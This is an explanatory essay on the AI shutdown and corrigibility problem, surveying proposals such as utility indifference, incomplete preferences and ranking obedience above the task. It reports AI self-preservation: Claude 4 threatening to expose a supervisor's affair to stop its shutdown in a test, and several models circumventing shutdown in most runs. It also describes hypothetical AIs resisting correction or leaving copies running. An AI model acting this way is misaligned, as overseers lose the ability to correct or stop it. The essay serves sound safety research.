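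Since unresolvable uncertainty doesn't help, designers need to know how much the AI still expects to learn. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, proposes to measure this by the expected divergence between the agent's present beliefs $P_t$ and its beliefs *m* steps later:

$$E\big[D(P_{t+m} \,\|\, P_t)\big]$$

This quantity can be zero even for an agent that is extremely unsure of its goal. According to the post, the expected gain also eventually falls to zero for an agent that carries on with its own policy. The AI therefore needs to understand the right goal well by the time it has little left to learn. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this understanding doesn't have to be perfect. A household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

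### An AI that expects to be wrong

A better repair would be an AI that keeps doubting itself even after it has learned everything it can. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the task as building an agent that reasons as if from its programmers' point of view. The programmers think they may have made mistakes, including in the formula that connects the AI's goal to evidence about people. They want the AI to think so too, and therefore to let them watch and correct it.

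An ordinary uncertain agent doesn't do this, and telling it that its goal depends on its programmers may make matters worse. By default, a sufficiently advanced agent would take the programmers apart to learn everything about them at the molecular level, update on what it found, and go ahead without them.

A commenter asked whether designers could prevent this by giving a high probability to goals under which almost every outcome is a disaster. The AI would probably be more careful while it was unsure, perhaps taking only very small steps until it knew more. But it would also have more reason to find out which outcomes were safe, and its caution would end once it was no longer unsure.

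Yudkowsky thinks the hard problem may have a fairly simple solution, because it doesn't depend on the details of what people value. Aliens who wanted to be able to correct their own AI would need the same solution. Under one candidate principle, the AI would imagine that it was prone to various errors and was building another AI, ask how it would want that AI to behave, and then behave that way itself. But he finds the idea of training in such a principle unnerving unless someone can state it formally. An AI could pass every test while it was less intelligent than its testers, and later draw quite different conclusions from the same principle.

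The self-doubt also has to survive the AI's attempts to improve its own reasoning. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, considers this the most important thing designers would need to guarantee in advance. It is easy to build a toy reasoner that never changes its mind about certain abstract claims, such as "my goals may be flawed". But a practical AI has to become confident about most things to be useful, so it would be an impressive achievement to make one that never became confident about this. Gillen compares what might go wrong to a person who consults an imagined mentor only when the mentor would know better, and who will therefore stop consulting them at some point.

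Yudkowsky asks why an AI with this kind of self-doubt wouldn't simply learn from it. Suppose the AI sees the nurse approaching and takes this as a sign that its whole way of reasoning about the patient is wrong. It can revise its beliefs accordingly, and it will then trust the revised beliefs. Designers want it to believe that the revised beliefs will also be wrong, however many times it revises them.

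He finds a similar structure in the Death in Damascus dilemma from decision theory. A man in Damascus must choose between staying and fleeing to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Whichever city he decides on, his decision is evidence that he should choose the other, so further thought never gives him a conclusion he can trust.

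Like the man in Damascus, an AI with the right sort of self-doubt would expect to be wrong whatever it concluded about its goal, but it could escape by shutting down. To choose that, it would have to believe that people will serve the true utility function better than it can, and that their attempt to switch it off is evidence of this. Yudkowsky says some non-standard decision theories can represent the dilemma well, but he isn't sure that any of them leads to reasoning that designers could use. The analogy also doesn't show how to give an AI this self-doubt, which is the hardest part. The man has a reliable source for his belief that he will choose wrongly, whereas designers would have to give the AI an equally stubborn belief about itself without making it useless for everything else. Wei Dai, commenting on michaelcohen's post, thought the possibilities described on Arbital and in a related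 post weren't very promising, and didn't know whether anyone was still pursuing them.

### Russell's reply

Russell denies that an assistance game would produce the AI in Alexander's story. In his comments to Alexander, he says the AI starts with a weak prior over utility functions and gradually converges. As long as it can learn more, it "will choose cautious actions, ask permission, observe more". An AI that is certain people want paperclips in one of three colours must have started by giving zero probability to everything else they might want. Russell says no designer should give it such a prior, and that the example only illustrates the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

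He rejects the premise that *T* could be far from *V*. Yudkowsky answers that the problem can arise even if the AI is still uncertain. The AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and then maximizes the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. Yudkowsky expects that average to be disastrously far from human values for any rule that anyone currently knows how to write down.

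Russell also questions whether the sixth option is available. In the off-switch game, the AI proposes an action and waits for permission, and "do nothing, keep observing" is also an action. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asks, "what's the issue?" If it isn't, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure people will allow it, so it should ask.

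This reply has some force because it challenges the assumption that resisting does little harm. People generally mind a great deal when a machine locks them out of a room. If the system's candidate goals include that preference and give it enough weight, locking out the nurse might lower the value of resisting by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and shutting down would score higher, by 0.7 to 0.5. But the engineers who defined long life as heartbeats might easily have left that preference out, and then the system would treat the locked door as harmless.

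Russell is also less worried about small errors. Suppose the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that an AI maximizing it would give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. He thinks that outcome would probably be far better than anything people could achieve by themselves. But Alexander writes that the argument applies even if the AI's utility function is only 0.1% different from the human one.

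They seem to mean different things by "0.1% different". Russell measures the difference by the results, and by that measure he is plainly right. But a utility function can match the true one on nearly everything and still lead to terrible results if an AI can score highly by sacrificing the one thing it leaves out. For example, a goal that covered everything about the patient's care except her consent might be very close to the right one as a description. Designers can check the description, but they can't measure the results in advance.

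Russell also objects to the charge that learning values only moves the problem up a level. He argues that if someone is asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, they have made progress once they write down an algorithm and prove that it works, and that by the critics' standard computer science has never made any progress. Yudkowsky agrees that learning values is progress towards an AI that nobody needs to stop, but denies that it is progress towards one that people can stop. If the designers left a line out of the rule for learning values, the AI wouldn't let them add it later.

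Alexander declined to choose between Russell and Yudkowsky, who both knew much more than he did. He thought their disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's claims make sense, and otherwise Russell's do. Yudkowsky has the stronger case on that question because, as Carey argued, an off switch shouldn't depend on an error-free prior.

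### Whether deference is the real issue

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that Yudkowsky's example proves little about uncertainty because it relies on the special assumption that the AI gives the true human utility function a probability of zero. Any advocate of the approach would insist on a prior that includes the truth. Vendrov then considers an AI that has such a prior and thinks shutdown would be bad by people's real values. If the AI is correct, people have no good reason to shut it down. If it isn't, it has made a mistake, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes.

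One reply to Vendrov's argument is that it works only for mistakes about facts. What counts as a mistake about values depends partly on ΔU, so an AI with a faulty ΔU can be wrong by its designers' standards but not by its own. Making such an AI more capable would make it pursue the wrong target more accurately. The argument therefore succeeds only if designers can make Vendrov's premise about the prior true.

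He thinks a suitable prior is easy to describe in the abstract, because designers could include every possible program, as AIXI does. Running a real agent on such a prior might be impossibly difficult, but he regards that as a separate problem. A sceptic asked what the programs would take as input, and how the AI would calculate which of them a given camera image supports. Even a complete list of possible goals is useless without a rule for how strongly each piece of human behaviour counts as evidence for each goal.

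Vendrov concludes that two other problems explain the difficulty better. Designers may choose a bad prior, and competition may favour AIs that are good at getting things done over AIs with accurate beliefs. He doesn't claim that the approach will work.

Christiano accepts the argument's premises but thinks the dispute is really about whether uncertainty spares designers from having to specify values correctly. Someone still has to write a procedure for learning values that gives the right answer given unlimited data, and many researchers think this is very hard. They are interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid that step, but fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about the goal doesn't.

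A designer could still be optimistic if the limit were far away. From a conversation with Russell, Christiano understood him to believe that specifying values may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science could keep up with AI, so people would always have a procedure good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AIs do much of the cognitive science. He is less interested in uncertainty as a safeguard against catastrophe. People obviously don't want an AI to kill everyone, so an AI that did so probably wouldn't have done it because it was unsure what they wanted.

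Shah doesn't find updated deference very compelling either, although he is also sceptical, for two other reasons, that uncertainty would make a superintelligence safe. It seems hard to build a distribution over utility functions that is guaranteed to include the true one. Carey made the same criticism of the off-switch result. It also seems hard to make the AI interpret its observations correctly, because no fact about the world determines how likely a person with certain values is to press a button. Designers have to choose a rule for this and can't ensure that it is right.

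If both difficulties disappeared, Shah thinks it would be fine for the AI to maximize expected utility, even though it would then prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such an AI aligned but not corrigible, so he rejects the premise that refusing shutdown is itself the failure. In Yudkowsky's notation, Shah's two difficulties are reasons why *T* might differ from *V*, so he and Yudkowsky have the same worry. They disagree mainly about whether it is helpful to describe that worry as a problem about deference.

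### Whether the demand is reasonable

A commenter on Gillen's post argues that permanent deference is impossible for a rational learner. If it hears the same people change their minds again and again, it will eventually suspect that they are confused or lying. The commenter expects an AI at or above human level to become at least as good at working out human values as people are at correcting it. It would then treat people's objections as data and obey them only out of politeness. On this view, corrigibility should mean accepting correction from people who have a good reason for it, and uncertainty provides as much of this corrigibility as anyone needs.

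The commenter also denies that an AI would be beyond correction once it had finished updating. Suppose it has considered every hypothesis it knows of and is confident that people are happy with what it is doing. Then, clearly frightened, they try to shut it down, and nothing suggests that they have misunderstood. If every one of the AI's hypotheses gave this a probability of about one in a billion (30 bits of evidence), the AI should suspect that the right hypothesis is missing from its list and think of new ones, as a physicist would if the sun rose in the west.

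Scientists do revise their ideas in this way, and an AI that could revise its goals the same way would be much safer than one whose possible goals were limited to three colours of paperclip. But the AI would need a standard for judging which new goals were better, and that standard would be part of ΔU.

The commenter's argument also depends on the AI being very surprised by an attempt to shut it down. If the AI believes that people panic and press the button by mistake one time in ten, a single press provides only about 3.3 bits of evidence against its current view. It would take about nine independent presses to reach 30 bits, and the presses might not be independent. For example, an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may hear them beg for chocolate and decide that they are embarrassed about their plain tastes. It would then expect them to ask for chocolate again, so it would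 learn almost nothing from a second request.

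## Ways to secure deference without relying on uncertainty

Several designs try to give an AI a reason to accept shutdown that lasts even after it has learned all it can about people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for one because they had already given up on using the AI's uncertainty for this. They imagine an AI that maximizes people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to stop it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

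They also rejected the idea of penalizing the AI for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. An AI that gains by deceiving its programmers has a reason to search for ways to influence them that the penalty doesn't cover. They wanted an AI that had no reason to resist in the first place. They compared adding a penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

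### Making the AI indifferent to the button

Suppose an AI has one utility function, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button. If the reward is too small, the AI will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the AI will try to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The right size for the reward may also change over time. An AI that wins the lottery, for example, has more to lose by shutting down.

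Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward so that the AI expects to do equally well in both cases. Let $a_1$ be what the AI does before people decide whether to press the button. After a press, the AI receives $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\ a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\ a_1]$$

The first term compensates the AI for what it would have expected to achieve without a press, and the second cancels what it expects to get from $U_S$. When a press comes, *f* is already fixed, so only $U_S$ can affect what the AI does next, and it shuts down. This doesn't depend on the AI being unsure of anything. An AI that had finished learning would calculate *f* from better predictions and be just as indifferent.

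But an indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the hospital's system is writing software for its infusion pumps. It can make the pumps obey shutdown commands, or leave that feature out to save a little time. In the made-up numbers below, $U_S$ includes a huge penalty if the pumps ignore a shutdown command.

| | Pumps that obey shutdown | Pumps that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
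| Expected $U_N$ if nobody presses | 95 | 95.01 |
| Expected $U_S$ if somebody presses | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction *f* | 94 | 1,095.01 |
| Total if somebody presses | 95 | 95.01 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the AI leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI will always make this choice, even if the gain is tiny and the damage to its ability to shut down is serious. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the AI act as though it had false beliefs, which can lead it to accept bad gambles.

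The formula also gives the AI a reason to arrange for its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches the toss, the expected $U_N$ is 5. The AI could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected $U_N$ given no press would be 10, and the AI builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

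Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might fix the problem with the coin. They are less hopeful about the pumps, because the technique works by compensating the AI for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

They also take $U_S$ as given, although they consider it hard to specify. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down would require parts of the AI to keep running for days. In the hospital, a nurse who shuts the system down may want one pump to stop and another to continue. The designers have to specify, using concepts in the AI's world model, which machines are part of the system and which of their states count as off.

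### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an AI should have no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times. Its preferences would be incomplete, whereas earlier theorems that predict resistance to shutdown all assume complete preferences, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them.

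One of the training prompts for this proposal asks a language model to write a policy memo. If the model keeps its default shutdown time, it can produce a memo that scores 7 or 6. If it requests more time, it can produce one that scores 10 or 8. Thornley's agent prefers 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but has no preference between a short option and a long one. An agent with complete preferences couldn't have this pattern, because if it were indifferent between the 7 and both long options, it would also have to be indifferent between 10 and 8. Thornley's agent chooses a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

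Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to behave like this. The agent plays the same game several times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, its reward for scoring *c* is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\ \frac{c}{m}$$

Here *m* is the best score available at the length the agent has chosen, so 7 out of 7 earns as much as 10 out of 10. The number *a* counts how often the agent has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first choice in the second round multiplies the agent's reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent with no memory can't switch deliberately, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

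Outside such games, an AI rarely chooses its shutdown time directly, but it may be able to change the odds. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, an agent trained in this way will never give anything up to do so. Suppose a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort this takes would lower the scores to 3 and 8. The expected score would still rise from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximized expected score would make the change. Thornley's agent would not, because the draft would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

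In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations. Their first agents collected coins in small mazes where pressing a button delayed shutdown. On a scale where 1 means choosing each of two lengths equally often, these agents scored about 0.75 in mazes they had never seen, compared with 0 for agents with ordinary training. They also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they chose, 74% compared with 64–67%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorizing the training mazes.

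They then trained language models on written choices. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two larger models and 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech.

| Model | What the test measured | Without this training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | How often it chose to influence its overseer at the cost of oversight | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% |
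| Llama-3.1-8B | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 42% | 23% |

The first result is weak evidence, because a model that had merely learned to choose at random between the two options would score about 50%. The other two are better evidence, since both models ended up well below 50%. But an agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never pay, and these models still gave that option a probability of roughly a quarter.

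The agent's learning what people want doesn't undermine this design, because its lack of preference about its shutdown time doesn't depend on its beliefs about people. Thornley means the design as a backstop for an AI with the wrong goals. Such an AI might still do harm before somebody presses the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that there is no limit to how much Thornley's agent can lose. In one of Thorstad's mazes, the agent can take two steps, or five if it presses the button, but it presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues had already argued that in uncertain settings, which include most real ones, the agent would treat the odds of shutdown as fixed and otherwise maximize expected utility. They compare it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will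 die. Such a person could still work hard, but wouldn't bother with a seat belt. Similarly, the hospital's system wouldn't spend anything on backup power to keep itself running, even if the patients needed it to stay on.

The designers must also define the length of a trajectory. In a maze, the length is the number of steps before the game ends. If an AI can copy itself to another server, its trajectory might end when the original stops, when the last copy stops, or when the last program it wrote stops. If the designers count only the original, the AI will have no preference about when people switch the original off. But for any given shutdown time, it may prefer to have left a copy running elsewhere.

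### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach lets the AI prefer to keep running but makes obedience matter more to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five scores. From most to least important, they reward it for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing its task. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five. Ignoring the middle three scores, suppose the task is always worth between −10 and 10 points, while the AI gains 50 points for waiting and loses 50 for going ahead without approval. Going ahead then earns it 100 points less than waiting does on approval and at most 20 more on the task, so the AI waits.

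Nayebi gives an AI five scores, one of which rewards it for waiting. The AI earns this reward whatever it believes about people's preferences, so learning more about them can't remove its reason to wait. In the partially observable off-switch game, an AI with private information sometimes bypassed even a perfectly rational person. Nayebi proves that an AI with the five scores always asks first in a single-round version of that game, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

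This approach requires somebody to approve everything the AI does, and they may approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that an AI can be fully correctable and still do more harm than good. To guarantee that it does some good on average, he adds two assumptions. The first is that the person switches the AI off whenever their information implies that the action will be worse than shutdown. The second is that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average, which would be false of a system keeping a patient alive.

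Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to an AI that has learned the five scores only approximately, but this theorem is much weaker than it looks. Its conditions can all hold only if γ, the weight the AI gives each round relative to the one before, is below one tenth, so the AI must give very little weight to anything beyond the present round. Even then, one of the factors that multiply the AI's errors passes a billion by the tenth round.

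The paper's definition of a working switch also has a problem. It counts the switch as working if an order to switch off would lead to a shutdown state, but it defines shutdown states to include every state that follows such an order. The switch therefore counts as working even if someone has cut its wires, so the AI can never lose points on the second score. To fix this, the designers would need an independent description of what it means for the AI to be off. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model ends its reply. Engineers can easily measure this probability, but a model could end its reply while programs it had started elsewhere kept running.

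Nayebi's weights work only because the task has a maximum value. Without a maximum, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) avoids this problem by using non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one value to take priority over any amount of another. The AI first compares options by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only if they tie.

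They think safety also requires uncertainty and incomplete preferences. Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to defer to people who make mistakes, as in their earlier model of the off-switch game. The incomplete preferences belong to the person, whereas in Thornley's proposal they belong to the AI. When developers ask people which of two answers is better, people have to choose even if they can't compare them, and they may choose differently the next time. An AI that assumes people can always compare two answers will mistake this inconsistency for irrationality, and in the off-switch game it has less reason to defer to an irrational person.

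The person's preference about shutdown also has to depend on what they have said, so that they want the AI to stop if they tell it to and to continue otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a simple idea but acknowledge that it would be hard for an AI to learn from examples of people's choices.

Giving obedience strict priority over the task still secures deference after the AI has learned everything, but it may make the AI useless. Soares and colleagues warned that an AI told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If nothing can outweigh obedience, a one-in-a-billion improvement in the chance of obeying outweighs any amount of progress on the task.

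### Making deference the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks that any goal other than corrigibility gives an AI reasons to resist correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose overriding objective is to empower certain people, called its principals, to guide, correct and control it. It would do useful work because its principals asked for it. In *0. CAST*, the overview of a series of posts, Harms warns against training an AI to be corrigible as just one of many desirable properties.

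Learning is less of a threat to deference in this design than in any of the others. In Alexander's comparison, an AI that was unsure of its goal had good reason to stop anyone from replacing the paper in the sealed envelope. Harms's AI would want its principals to be able to replace the paper, and the more it learned about them, the better it could help. But it would have no independent reason to refuse a cruel order, so avoiding cruelty would depend entirely on who its principals were.

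The designers would have to define both "principal" and "empower". Harms considers manipulation the hardest part. The hospital's system would change what a nurse wants by telling her about a drug's side effects, whether its summary was accurate or misleading. An AI that drew the line between informing and manipulating in slightly the wrong place could steer its principals towards its own conclusions and count this as empowering them. One reader of Harms's posts suggested that once an AI was attached to a slightly mistaken idea of its principals' power, it would be hard to train the AI out of it.

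Arbital recommends against relying on any single principle of this kind. Yudkowsky thinks a general tendency to defer might serve as a second line of defence, but he also wants specific safeguards, such as a suspend button and cautious planning. This seems sensible while the idea remains untested. When podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no one had run experiments on it, and Harms was looking for collaborators.

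### Training a model to defer when it is sure it is right

Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on walks, but when he tells it to drop something, it prefers to drop it. A trained AI might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, even if it is certain about the work.

Anthropic aims for something like this in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The company doesn't want deference to be Claude's only value, because it worries that an AI trained only to conform would have no other ethics to fall back on if it rejected conformity. It therefore tries to give Claude good values of its own, but wants Claude, for now, to place a higher priority on not undermining human oversight than on those values.

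Claude may be confident that resisting correction would be right, and may even be correct. The reason for this priority is that training is imperfect, and people can't yet verify whether a particular model's values and judgement are good enough to trust. A model that accepted correction only when it agreed would refuse it when bad training had left it confidently wrong. Anthropic therefore wants a commitment that doesn't depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. Claude may argue, or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes rule out the better action, and admits that the loss may not be small.

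This is a good answer to fully updated deference because it relies on people's uncertainty about the AI, which the AI can't remove by studying people more closely. The argument explains why people should want an AI to have this disposition, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

Claude also has to judge who is entitled to correct it, and it could be wrong. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say. If someone steals the model, or people inside the company bypass those processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not resist shutdown. This rule limits the harm from a mistaken judgment, since a model that wrongly rejected its real overseers should stop working for them without fighting them.

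The evidence on trained deference is mixed, and the main experiments tested models from before the constitution. In a test Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In a broader study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models work through maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction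 to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put the rules that should take precedence, than when it came from the user.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence of danger. The task was harmless, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to make way for a more capable system. This is reassuring about how models respond to clear requests, but these models had no particular reason to think that shutting down would be a mistake.

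Researchers also disagree about whether trained deference would extend to situations unlike those in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could make deference stable, but notes that this fails if the disposition to defer doesn't generalize.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar constructed a case in which a trained AI would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. They start with any goal that fits the training data and favours shutdown in that situation. Swapping the values this goal gives to shutdown and to a state the AI can keep returning to produces another goal that fits the data equally well. If the AI is patient enough, the new goal favours staying on. When there are many such states, most of the goals that fit the data favour staying on, so if training were equally likely to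 produce any of them, the AI would probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need separate training not to steal albino snakes, and he argues that language models generalize in much the same way. He is probably right about requests that resemble those in training. But an order to stop might not resemble them closely enough if it comes from people who understand far less than the AI and concerns a plan the AI has good reason to think is correct.
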